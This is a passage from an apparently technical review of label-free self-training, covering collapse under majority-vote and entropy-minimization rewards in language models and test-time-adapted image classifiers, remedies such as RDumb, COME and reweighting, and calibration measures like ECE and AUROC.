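The search requires many samples if the best-scoring response is rare. If its probability is 0.001, a model has to draw about 1,000 samples to see it once. Huang and colleagues define coverage as the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the best response. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed for sharpening grows at least in proportion to coverage. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this growth for some families of models, though their proof requires the best response to be ahead of the others by a clear margin.

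The team first tested the idea without training, by sampling up to 50 responses to each question and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and beat greedy decoding for many of them. They then fine-tuned two models on the selected responses. Accuracy on the competition problems in MATH rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini and 9% for Mistral-7B, relative to greedy decoding by the original models. On GSM8K, Phi-3.5-Mini gained only 2%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team chose model-task combinations that had looked promising without training and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

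Drawing more samples sometimes made results worse. In some cases the original model was too weak for its log-probability to be a useful guide. In others, such as GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, selection favored short responses that left out the reasoning needed to reach a correct answer. Both failures occurred with a fixed self-reward and no change to the model, so sharpening can go wrong without any feedback loop.

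In the formulas above, an answer with zero probability stays at zero, and no answer can overtake a more probable one unless a vote favors it by chance. Researchers disagree about whether real training is limited in this way. *Phantom Gains* (2026) cites one group arguing that self-training can't move probability to responses outside the original model's range, and another arguing that prolonged training can. The formulas also leave out the interactions between problems in a real network.

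### Many problems with shared parameters

Shared parameters can make wrong votes less harmful. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports a case in which the majority vote gave 7.5% of responses a different reward than the true answers would have. The errors pointed in different directions for different problems and largely canceled out across a batch. On a measure where 1 means the reward moves the model in the same direction as true answers would, majority voting scored 0.997, while rewarding the answer from a randomly chosen response scored 0.961.

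A push that is the same for every problem doesn't cancel, however. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models what happens when such a push feeds on majority votes. Each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −, and the model's preference on problem i is a logit

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

A logit of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a positive logit means + is more likely. The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects all the problems, with a strength set by the coupling λ. In a language model, v could represent a tendency to use a certain format, give short answers or choose a particular number.

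With three samples per vote, the average push on a single problem's logit is

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of +. The push is toward the answer that is already more likely. It gets stronger as the logit moves away from zero, peaks at 0.096 when the logit is 1.32 (a probability of 79%), and then fades.

Suppose the model leans toward + on half the problems and toward − on the other half, with logits of a and −a. The pushes on v cancel. If sampling noise then shifts all the logits toward + by a small amount w, the model becomes slightly more confident on the first half and less confident on the second. When a is below 1.32, more confidence means a stronger push, so the first half outweighs the second. The net push on v is then toward +, which enlarges the shift. When a is above 1.32, the effect reverses and the shift shrinks.

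Whether the shift gets large enough to matter depends on a race. A problem's own parameter learns only when that problem comes up, so with step size η its confidence grows at a rate of (η/N) × F(a). The shared parameter learns from every problem, so the common shift grows at a rate of ηλ² × F′(a) × w, where F′ is the slope of F. This second rate doesn't depend on N. Dividing it by the first removes time from the equation:

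d(ln w)/da = λ²N × F′(a)/F(a)

Adding up this growth from the initial confidence a to the point where it stops, at 1.32, gives the total amplification on a logarithmic scale:

Λ = λ²N × ln[0.096/F(a)]

More problems mean slower individual learning, which gives the common shift longer to grow. If it grows enough to overcome the model's preference on the − problems, they all switch to +. Ding's simulations put the required amplification at about 2.6, meaning that the initial noise grows roughly 13-fold. The critical number of problems is then

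N_c = 2.6 / (λ² × ln[0.096/F(a)])

For an initial logit of 0.5, p is 0.62 and F is 0.0575, so the logarithm is 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1, the critical number is 2.6/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 500.

### Simulations of the collective model

Ding simulated this case with real sampling and voting, starting with the right majority answer on 80% of the problems. Accuracy stayed near 0.80 when the number of problems was below a measured threshold of 536. Above it, the model came to give the same answer to every problem, as image classifiers sometimes do, so the self-assessed reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 0.50. This could explain why He and colleagues saw training stay stable on small sets but fail on large ones, a pattern that no single-problem theory predicts.

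The match between 500 and 536 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ding fitted the value of 2.6 to simulations of this kind. Changes in the threshold are a better test. Changing the coupling moved the threshold from 60 to 5,750 problems, with a slope close to the predicted one. At an initial logit of 1.1, the formula predicts a threshold of about 10,000 problems, and the simulations gave 8,740. When every logit started above 1.32, no answers changed, even in runs ten times longer. Making the batches 16 times larger only about doubled the threshold.

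Ding added a second coupling, in which becoming more confident on one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to the others. This is a simple form of generalization, and it speeds up individual learning relative to the common shift. When this coupling was strong enough, no run collapsed at any size up to 32,768 problems. Shared parameters can therefore cause or prevent the collapse, depending on what the problems share through them.

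### A small Transformer

In the simulations, Ding set the couplings by hand. To test the theory on a real network, he trained a two-layer Transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. After a short warm-up with correct answers, the network trained on its own majority votes. Ding counted a run as collapsed if more than three quarters of the training problems ended with the same answer.

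He compared a plain network with an antisymmetric one, which processes each input a second time with its halves swapped and subtracts the two results. Any change that favors + equally on all inputs cancels in the subtraction, so this network has no shared direction. He then added a bias parameter that restored a shared direction.

| Network | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|
| Plain | 190 of 252 |
| Antisymmetric | 0 of 168 |
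| Antisymmetric, weak shared bias | 132 of 168 |
| Antisymmetric, strong shared bias | 335 of 336 |

The absence of collapse in the antisymmetric network is partly built in. If the network answers + to an input, it must answer − when the halves are swapped, so it can't give every possible input the same answer. Adding a single parameter to an otherwise identical network brought the collapse back, which is a more convincing result. As the theory predicts, collapse in the plain network became more common with more training problems and with a higher sampling temperature, which makes the model less certain.

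Ding was less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. He measured the couplings in each network before the label-free training, put them into his simulator, and compared its majority prediction with the actual outcome for 154 combinations of network, settings and training-set size. The predictions were right 71% of the time, while always predicting collapse would have been right 73% of the time. Of the 44 errors, 43 were combinations that collapsed despite a prediction of stability. One plain network was so confident at the start that its predicted amplification was essentially zero, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The simulator was much better at ranking runs by risk than at locating the threshold for collapse.

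Some of the errors arose because the couplings changed during training. In one antisymmetric network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in a single pass through the data. The plain networks changed much less, so Ding suggests other causes for their unexpected collapses: chance imbalances in small training sets and other shared directions that the mathematical model leaves out. He did not test a pretrained language model, which could have many such directions.

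The same gap limits his proposed remedy, a marginal-entropy bonus. The bonus rewards the model for keeping the two answers equally common across a batch, while letting it become certain about each problem. In the simulations, a bonus weight of 0.5 or more prevented collapse at every size tested, up to 8,192 problems, and accuracy stayed near its starting level. In real use, such a bonus would also push the model away from the truth if one answer were much more common.

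In the plain Transformer, the same bonus weights prevented all 24 runs from collapsing onto one answer, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The networks became confident in an arbitrary rule that gave + about as often as −, and no simple feature of the input matched that rule more than 58% of the time. The bonus blocked only the direction that moves all answers the same way, so another direction that moves many answers together but keeps the totals balanced could grow instead. Ding concludes that a complete remedy would have to damp every shared direction unrelated to the model's current predictions. Even this remedy would only protect the initial majorities, including the wrong ones.

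## Experiments with image classifiers

A network whose predictions share parameters could amplify its own errors or average them out, and experiments on image classifiers have found both. Experiments up to 2024 showed that entropy minimization improves accuracy in short runs but often ruins it in long ones. Work from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on why this happens.

### Tent, step by step

Wang and colleagues built Tent around the normalization layers that most image classifiers already contain. Inside a classifier, each layer computes many channels, and each channel responds to some visual pattern. A normalization layer puts a channel on a standard scale and then rescales it:

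x′ = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

Here x is the channel's value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. A deployed classifier normally uses the μ and σ saved from the training images. If the new images are foggy, the saved values no longer match the channel's actual mean and standard deviation.

Tent discards the saved values of μ and σ and computes them from the current batch, which is 64 images in the ImageNet experiments. After the classifier outputs its predictions for the batch, Tent computes their entropy and takes one gradient step on γ and β in every normalization layer. These make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. Because the step comes after the predictions, it only affects later batches. The process continues for as long as images arrive.

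All the images in a batch share the same γ and β, so a change that makes one prediction more confident and ten others less confident doesn't lower the total entropy. Adjusting only these few parameters also limits how far the model can move from what it learned in training. When Wang and colleagues used the entropy loss to adjust every parameter, the model was never better than the unadapted one. Adjusting only the last layer improved results at first, then made them worse with further steps.

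*Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) examines how entropy minimization affects predictions for individual images. For each image, the loss favors higher confidence in the leading prediction, right or wrong. Yet after long adaptation, the model had become less confident in its original prediction for most of the misclassified images. The gradients from images correctly classified into a given class pointed in similar directions, and together they outweighed the gradients from images misclassified into it. The reward for a single prediction, though easy to derive, can therefore be a poor guide to how that prediction changes.

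### Early results

The main test was ImageNet-C, which corrupts photographs from 1,000 classes in 15 ways, such as noise, blur and snow, at five levels of severity. Tent had an error rate of 44.0%. Recomputing μ and σ without minimizing entropy gave 49.9%, and the best earlier method, which trains the classifier on adversarial noise beforehand, gave 50.2%.

Much of Tent's advantage over an unadapted model comes from the recomputed statistics. On heavily corrupted images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics alone and 14.3% with Tent. Recomputing the statistics, which involves no reward, accounts for 23.5 of the 26.5 points by which Tent reduced the error rate. Measuring the effect of entropy minimization itself therefore requires comparing Tent with the recomputed statistics alone.

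Tent also helped a classifier trained on photographed house numbers (the SVHN dataset) to read handwritten digits (MNIST). The error rate fell from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the new images, and to 6.5% after 100 passes, so long training isn't always harmful. But when the classifier was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. With so many initial predictions wrong, there was little reason to expect greater confidence to help. A method that could also use the labeled training data reduced the error rate to 38.7%.

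Wang and colleagues nevertheless thought that entropy was safer than other label-free objectives. Earlier methods had trained classifiers on proxy tasks, such as predicting how far an image had been rotated. Too much progress on a proxy task can interfere with the real one, so designers have to choose the proxy carefully and balance the two. Wang and colleagues argued that entropy avoids this problem because it is computed directly from the classifier's predictions on the real task. Their own measurements on corrupted CIFAR-100 images gave this only modest support, with a rank correlation of 0.22 between the change in entropy and the change in supervised loss.

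### Longer runs

Lee and colleagues ran Tent through a sequence of 15 kinds of image corruption 50 times without resetting the model. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was 12.56% after the first round and 45.84% after the last, compared with 18.27% for the unadapted model. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the error rate rose from 68.53% to 98.10%. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 36.04% to 42.34%, which was still better than no adaptation.

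These runs repeated the same images, so overtraining on them may have caused part of the damage. *RDumb* used a much longer and more varied stream of 7.5 million images per run, each freshly cropped and corrupted. Every image had two corruptions, and over the stream one slowly faded out while the other grew, as when fog turns to rain. The mixture kept an unadapted reference model's accuracy nearly constant, so any decline had to come from the adaptation. The table gives the average accuracy in percent at three levels of difficulty.

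| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New batch statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Filtered entropy (ETA) | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Filtered entropy, penalty for moving the weights (EATA) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Filtered entropy, regular resets (RDumb) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent differs from the row above it only in its entropy steps. At medium difficulty, those steps reduced accuracy from 27.9% to 1.4%, which is clear evidence that optimizing the entropy objective can make accuracy worse.

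ETA, an earlier method, skips images with high entropy and images whose predictions resemble the average of past ones. On a benchmark a tenth as long, it scored 43.8%, ahead of the more cautious EATA, and looked perfectly stable. The longer stream exposed the failure. (*RDumb* says that a model has collapsed as soon as it does worse than the unadapted one, which is a looser standard than a nearly perfect objective with ruined accuracy.)

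Collapse can also happen quickly. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on images with heavy artificial snow. Accuracy improved briefly and then dropped, until the model was assigning extremely high probability to one class. Accuracy rose and fell in the same way when they filtered out the images with the highest entropy and adapted on the rest. Tent averaged 10.5% accuracy on snow, compared with 24.5% for the unadapted model. Across all 15 corruptions, however, Tent averaged 52.8% and the unadapted model 39.8%, so an average over conditions can hide a collapse in one of them.

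### Why the gains come first

The usual explanation of the early gains is that confident predictions tend to be right, so reinforcing them helps. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this on noisy ImageNet images by removing every image that the model had initially classified correctly (45% of the set) and running Tent on the rest. Accuracy on held-out images rose by 10.50%, compared with 12.38% when Tent had all the images. When they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, the gain was still 7.88%.

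Every leading answer that Tent sharpened had started out wrong, yet the model got better at recognizing other images, which is strange if entropy minimization rewards answers one at a time. Press and colleagues explain this by the effect on embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent each image just before its final layer. Entropy minimization pulls the embeddings into tighter clusters and pushes the clusters apart. An image near the edge of a cluster can end up closer to other images of its class, even if the model's original label for it was wrong.

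They followed this process for up to 50,000 steps on three families of corrupted images, measuring how tight the clusters were and how far they lay from the average embeddings of clean images. The clusters tightened in more than 98% of cases, both in the first phase, when accuracy rises to its peak, and in the second, when it declines. In the first phase, the clusters stayed near the clean embeddings, and accuracy tended to rise more when they tightened more (a correlation of 0.70). In the second, they drifted away, and accuracy tended to fall more when they drifted farther (a correlation of −0.79). Tent doesn't update the last layer, which turns embeddings into classes, so that layer presumably misclassifies embeddings that have moved too far.

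Correlations can't establish that the drift causes the errors, but Press and colleagues drew a useful prediction from their account. If a model already handles a dataset well, its clusters should already be well formed and adaptation should change few of its answers. They therefore used the number of changed answers, weighted by initial confidence, to estimate accuracy on a dataset without using its labels, although converting changes into accuracy required some labeled images from other datasets. Over 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average, compared with 8.17 for the best competing method.

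A separate analysis in *RDumb* tracked the size of the weights. In a toy model with one normalization layer and one linear layer, entropy minimization either settled at high accuracy or improved and then collapsed, depending on the noise in the data. The weights kept growing in both the toy model and a real network, but they grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed, so their size is not much use as a warning.

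### Skewed predictions

Tent's loss contains a counterweight that earlier work had mostly overlooked. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, published in November 2025, split the entropy of a prediction into two parts. Since log pₖ is the logit zₖ minus log Σ exp(zⱼ),

H = −Σ pₖzₖ + log Σ exp(zₖ)

Minimizing the sum on the left rewards the classes that already lead. Minimizing the logarithm on the right restrains those same classes, because it pushes every logit down in proportion to its probability. For the blurred photograph, with probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the sum pushes the cat logit up by 1.01 and the logarithm pushes it down by 0.70. The difference is +0.31, the same as from the ordinary entropy gradient.

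Ma and his coauthors see two faults in this combination. The first is that the two pushes cancel when a prediction is nearly certain, so the gradient fades and the images that probably offer the most reliable guidance contribute almost nothing. They call this "reward collapse", although it isn't directly related to a collapse in accuracy. The second is a bias toward easy classes. After they ran Tent on noisy ImageNet images with equal numbers from every class, the model predicted some classes much more often than others.

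Their ablations tested a fix for each fault. For the first, they divided each image's loss by the size of its rewarding push. For the second, they replaced the restraining part with one based on a running average of the model's predictions, so that classes the model habitually favors meet more resistance. They tried both fixes on two networks, with one corruption at a time and with a changing sequence of corruptions. The fix for class bias helped more in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth, which suggests that class bias is the bigger problem. With a Vision Transformer on single corruptions, for example, Tent's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 54.0% with the first fix, 58.1% with the second and 61.5% with both.

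Removing the restraining part entirely raised accuracy in three of the four comparisons and lowered it in the other, from 53.1% to 48.6%. So the restraining part isn't a dependable safeguard, and its absence alone can't explain collapse.

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (June 2026), a study of medical images, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues found that the skew starts before adaptation. They compared how often a model predicted its most favored class before and after entropy minimization, using images held out from adaptation.

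| Images | Most favored class | True share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Breast tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The breast-tissue model came from a single hospital, and differences in staining and scanners at other hospitals made it classify too many samples as normal. Adaptation nearly removed this skew at hospital 4, where it was mild, but at hospital 5, where it was severe, adaptation made the model classify every sample as normal, including all the tumors. In the fog example, the winning class probably won because fog looks like the steam from a geyser.

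Nielen and colleagues attribute this to merging clusters. The shift in the images moves many tumor samples across the fixed decision boundary, into the region that the last layer classifies as normal. Entropy minimization then treats the mixed group as one cluster and tightens it, which draws in more ambiguous samples and strengthens the effect of the next update. The shared drift in Ding's model involves a similar feedback loop, but that loop can start from sampling noise alone.

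They call this skew the root cause of collapse, which seems too strong. The skew explains well why a model fails within a few hundred batches on fog, but Press and colleagues describe a slower failure, in which a model first improves and only later drifts away from its training data. A model could fail in either way, and a small skew might grow large over a long enough run.

### Remedies as tests

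A remedy that works should provide some evidence of what was going wrong. The remedies that hold up in long runs all add information that entropy lacks, but they add different kinds.

Sample filtering rests on a poorly supported idea, that uncertain inputs cause the damage. ETA failed in the long stream despite its filter, and the *COME* experiment found the same in a short one. Press and colleagues got good results from images that were more uncertain than average and all initially misclassified. Lee and colleagues had more success with a different filter, which keeps an image only if the adapted model is at least as confident in the original label as the original model was. After 50 rounds, Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10 images was 14.10% with this filter and 45.84% without it. By then, filtered Tent was barely better than new batch statistics alone, which gave an error rate of 14.49%. Lee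 and colleagues' loss also included a term that rewards variety among predictions, which may explain some of the improvement.

Resets can be used without knowing why accuracy declines. RDumb combines ETA's filtered loss with a return to the original weights every 1,000 steps, and it matched or beat far more elaborate methods. This worked because ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then declined slowly. The result implies that the damage accumulates in the weights and that most of the benefit comes early, but it doesn't show what accumulates. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single interval will suit every case. The 1,000-step interval was chosen by a search on other corruptions with known labels, although intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps did almost as well. RDumb can also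 do worse than no adaptation. On the hardest stream, one type of Vision Transformer had 8.0% accuracy with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

SAR, a method from 2023, is designed to make the updates safer. According to *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025), it skips images that produce large gradients and looks for flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Its results are inconsistent. In Han's tests on 15 corruptions in sequence, its average error rate was 45.2%, compared with 51.0% for Tent. In a similar sequence without resets, Qingyang Zhang and colleagues saw its accuracy fall to 26.5% on the ninth corruption and 0.1% on the tenth, the level of random guessing. On the medical images, Nielen and colleagues found its accuracy mostly identical to that of the unadapted model. SAR's precautions can evidently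 delay a collapse, or avoid it by changing the model very little, but the loss still determines the direction of the updates.

*COME* gives the classifier an extra option that amounts to "I do not know". The method takes the exponential of each logit, subtracts 1, and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get the belief in each class. The remaining share is the uncertainty, which goes to "I do not know". Suppose the exponentials for cat, dog and fox are 7, 2 and 1. The beliefs are then 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and the uncertainty is 0.3. If the exponentials are 70, 20 and 10, the ordinary probabilities are the same, but the uncertainty is only 0.03. *COME* minimizes the entropy over the classes and the extra option together, so the model can in principle lower its loss by increasing the uncertainty.

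The option alone barely changed Tent's average accuracy, which was 52.8% without it and 52.7% with it. This is because a pretrained model usually assigns much more belief to its leading class than to uncertainty, and the loss favors whichever is already largest. *COME* therefore also stops the loss from rewarding larger logits overall, which keeps the uncertainty close to its original level. This constraint alone raised the average to 60.9%, and combining it with the option gave 61.2%. Adding the option to the constraint helped much more on the worst of the 15 corruptions, where accuracy rose from 25.5% to 51.7%. These results suggest that unlimited growth in confidence contributes to collapse. The remedy also depends on the original model's uncertainty estimates.

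Reweighting the loss is the most direct test of the idea of skewed predictions. Nielen and colleagues' only change to the loss is to divide each image's entropy by the number of classes times the current share of predictions in its predicted class. If a model calls 85% of samples normal and 15% tumors, a normal prediction gets a weight of 0.59 and a tumor prediction a weight of 3.33. Tent's accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of chance, on a substantial fraction of hospital pairs, while the reweighted version didn't collapse on any. With one network, reweighting raised average accuracy on the breast-tissue images from 87.4% to 96.5%, compared with 87.9% for Tent.

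Removing the skew prevents the collapse, which is good evidence that the skew helps cause it. But the remedy assumes that the classes are about equally common, as they were in these tests. In a screening program where few samples contain tumors, the same weights would push the model toward reporting too many. The ImageNet tests give some sign of this weakness. When images arrived sorted by class, the default version reached 42.2% accuracy with a Vision Transformer, behind Tent's 53.0%. Averaging the class shares over a longer period raised its accuracy to 56.2%.

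Ranked entropy minimization trains a classifier to be more confident when more of the image is visible. Han and colleagues make versions of each image with 0%, 10% and 20% hidden, masking the patches that the network attends to most, which usually contain the object. One loss trains the predictions for the more heavily masked versions to match those for the less masked ones. Another penalizes the model unless its entropy is lower, by a set margin, on the less masked versions. A classifier that gives every input the same certain answer would minimize entropy, but it can't satisfy this ranking because its entropy is zero on every version.

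On the sequence of 15 ImageNet corruptions, this method had an error rate of 39.2%, against 51.0% for Tent, 55.8% for no adaptation and 35.7% for training on the true labels. On the smaller CIFAR images, the model collapsed early when Han and colleagues removed the new losses. Their result fits the view that plain entropy minimization fails because it rewards confidence equally, with or without evidence. They concede that hiding the object doesn't always make a prediction harder, and they have no proof that the ranking must hold.

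### What a classifier can't show

In the fog example, training clearly favored a behavior nobody chose. Entropy is the same whichever class the network is certain of, so the loss itself did not favor geysers. The network happened to be biased toward that class on foggy images, and minimizing the loss extended the bias to nearly all its predictions. This is strong evidence for the behavioral reading of a hidden reward.

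An image classifier can only choose from a fixed list of classes, so it can't give a shorter answer, refuse a request or fall back on a stock phrase, as a language model can. Its collapse onto one label is therefore weak evidence of which of these behaviors a language model would drift toward, or whether it would drift at all.

These classifiers also cannot influence which images they see. In the *RDumb* stream, the next image is the same whether the model calls the current one a geyser or a dog. A language model's first token, by contrast, changes the context for its second. Because the classifiers make only one prediction per image, these experiments provide no evidence for or against a model steering its own later inputs, which the policy-gradient term can reward.

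For the same reason, experiments with standard image classifiers cannot test the dispositional reading. The test requires real choices, and these classifiers have no output for choosing an easy image over a useful one.

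## Measurements of overconfidence

The classifier that labeled nearly every foggy photograph a geyser was overconfident, but a model can become overconfident long before it collapses, even while its accuracy is improving. Researchers detect this by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on test sets whose correct answers they withhold from it.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group predictions with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its group. If a classifier makes 100 predictions, all at 95% confidence, and 70 are correct, the gap is 25 percentage points and the ECE is 25%. If it makes another 100 predictions at 60% confidence and 60 are correct, the gap for that group is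 zero and the ECE over all 200 is 12.5%.

ECE counts underconfidence too, so a high value alone doesn't establish overconfidence. It also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% means that confidence is no better than random guessing at telling them apart.

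Adaptation can improve accuracy while worsening calibration, because confidence can rise faster than accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and average confidence rises from 55% to 80%, the gap between them grows from 5 percentage points to 20.

### Image classifiers

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on CIFAR-10 images with one kind of added noise. Calibration error rose steadily and had tripled by the end of the run. Keeping the noise the same was important because calibration error also fluctuated a lot when they fed a changing sequence of corruptions to a model that wasn't adapting.

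On the sequence of 15 ImageNet corruptions, Jisu Han and colleagues measured an ECE of 5.3% without adaptation and 12.6% with Tent, although Tent made fewer errors. Ranked entropy minimization made the fewest errors of the methods they compared and had an ECE of 8.7%. Methods that don't minimize entropy directly can also be overconfident. ViDA, which trains a model to match a slowly changing average of its own past versions, had the highest ECE, at 14.6%.

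Results in *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (Han, Yang and Kim, 2026) seem to show the opposite. The table gives ECE in percent on heavily corrupted images.

| Images | No adaptation | New batch statistics only | Tent | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.2 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.7 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 23.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 16.2 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 31.0 |

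Tent was better calibrated than the unadapted model on all three datasets. The improvement came from recomputing the batch statistics, and the entropy steps then made calibration worse by 0.2 to 0.6 points. That is a small loss given the errors they removed. On CIFAR-10, recomputing the statistics alone cut errors to 87% of the unadapted model's level, while full Tent cut them to 74%.

The network in Jisu Han's experiment was a Vision Transformer, which normalizes each image separately. It has no saved batch statistics to replace, so it gets no calibration benefit from replacing them to offset the harm to calibration from the entropy steps. It also adapted through all 15 corruptions without a reset, which gave overconfidence more time to build up. These differences probably explain most of the disagreement, although these papers include no side-by-side test of them.

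Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides every logit by a constant chosen in advance, which works poorly on a model that keeps changing. When Nam and colleagues applied it to Tent on CIFAR-100 images with changing corruptions, the ECE was still 51.7% at an accuracy of 45.7%. A model with the same accuracy that was always 100% certain would have had an ECE of 54.3%. They reduced the ECE to 6.6% by checking how often the model's prediction stayed the same under small changes to the image's style, instead of using its probabilities. The adapted network evidently still held useful information about which answers were right that its probabilities no longer reflected.

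### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Entropy minimization needs confident predictions to be right more often than less confident ones, but it doesn't need good calibration. The false-positive rates in *COME* measure that ordering more directly than ECE does. The false-positive rate is the share of correct predictions that fall below a confidence threshold set just high enough for 95% of mistakes to fall below it, so lower is better. Qingyang Zhang and colleagues measured it on ImageNet photographs in three settings.

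| Setting | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | SAR | Tent with COME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption at a time | 67.5% | 70.1% | 65.1% | 66.7% | 66.5% |
| All corruptions, no resets | 68.4% | 71.8% | 70.3% | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| Unfamiliar objects mixed in | 66.3% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 67.6% | 61.6% |

Plain entropy minimization made the rate slightly worse in every setting. EATA and SAR, which also minimize entropy but filter their inputs, improved it when they adapted to one corruption at a time and worsened it in the other two settings. SAR's 80.8% reflects its collapse partway through. Most of the differences are small, and the rates are high because the unadapted model's confidence was already unreliable. The comparison is also slightly unfair to adaptation, because adaptation corrects some mistakes and those that remain may be the hardest to detect.

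During a single run on snowy images, Tent's false-positive rate fell briefly and then climbed, while its accuracy rose briefly and then dropped. In another test, which mixed noisy photographs with objects from unknown classes, the model's confidence after entropy minimization was almost identical for right predictions, wrong predictions and unknown objects, so it provided little information that further training could use.

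### Three kinds of confidence in language models

A language model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to its tokens, the share of its sampled responses that agree on an answer, or the number it gives when asked how sure it is. These can differ widely, as when a model states 90% on a question where only half its samples agree. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) calls a model faithfully calibrated if its stated confidence matches the agreement among its samples, and factually calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so a model can be either one without the other.

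Among label-free rewards, negative entropy and self-certainty favor concentrated token probabilities, while majority voting favors agreement among sampled answers. None of them rewards the model for stating higher confidence, so any change in stated confidence would be a side effect.

Liu and colleagues write that rewards based on self-certainty and entropy have helped improve factual calibration. They cite earlier work but give no figures, and the claim can't hold for every kind of confidence in long runs. Once majority voting has pushed a model to give the same answer every time, agreement is close to 100% on every question, so the ECE of that agreement is close to the error rate. If the majority is right on 60% of questions, the ECE approaches 40 points, even if voting raised accuracy during the run. In Ding's collapsed simulations, it was about 50 points. A run that stops early would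 have a lower ECE, and the calculation doesn't apply to stated confidence.

### Training with correct answers

A rise in confidence under a label-free reward should be compared with a control, because rewarding correct answers also makes language models more confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers only. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with others to the same question. The model's average confidence, measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

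| Measure | Token probability, before | After | Stated confidence, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 57.4 |
| ECE | 31.1 | 24.8 | 43.5 | 37.2 |
| Positive calibration error | 31.2 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| AUROC | 79.6 | 74.9 | 60.9 | 53.2 |

Positive calibration error is meant to isolate overconfidence by counting only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose for token probability, which is the paper's main evidence that correct-answer training causes overconfidence. But ECE fell for token probability, and both measures fell for stated confidence. The paper defines positive calibration error as the sum of some of the terms in ECE, so it cannot be larger than ECE, yet after training the paper reports a positive calibration error of 36.2% and an ECE of 24.8%. The reported positive calibration errors are probably averages over the overconfident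 groups alone. If so, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened within those groups while calibration improved overall.

The fall in AUROC is easier to interpret. It means that both kinds of confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence ended barely better than chance.

Ma and colleagues argue that rewards for correctness inherently encourage overconfidence, since a model gets the highest reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. Their proof shows that this is one optimum but not the only one. A model that divided its probability between two correct responses would get the same reward. Certainty about a correct answer isn't overconfidence, but it becomes a problem when the model is equally certain of wrong answers to new questions.

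Another experiment with the same model and stated confidence fits that explanation. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also trained on mathematics with correct answers, then tested on both mathematics and general questions. On mathematics, ECE fell from 34.4% to 31.5% as accuracy improved. On the general questions, ECE rose from 46.9% to 51.5% and accuracy fell from 45.4% to 43.9%.

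### What is specific to label-free rewards

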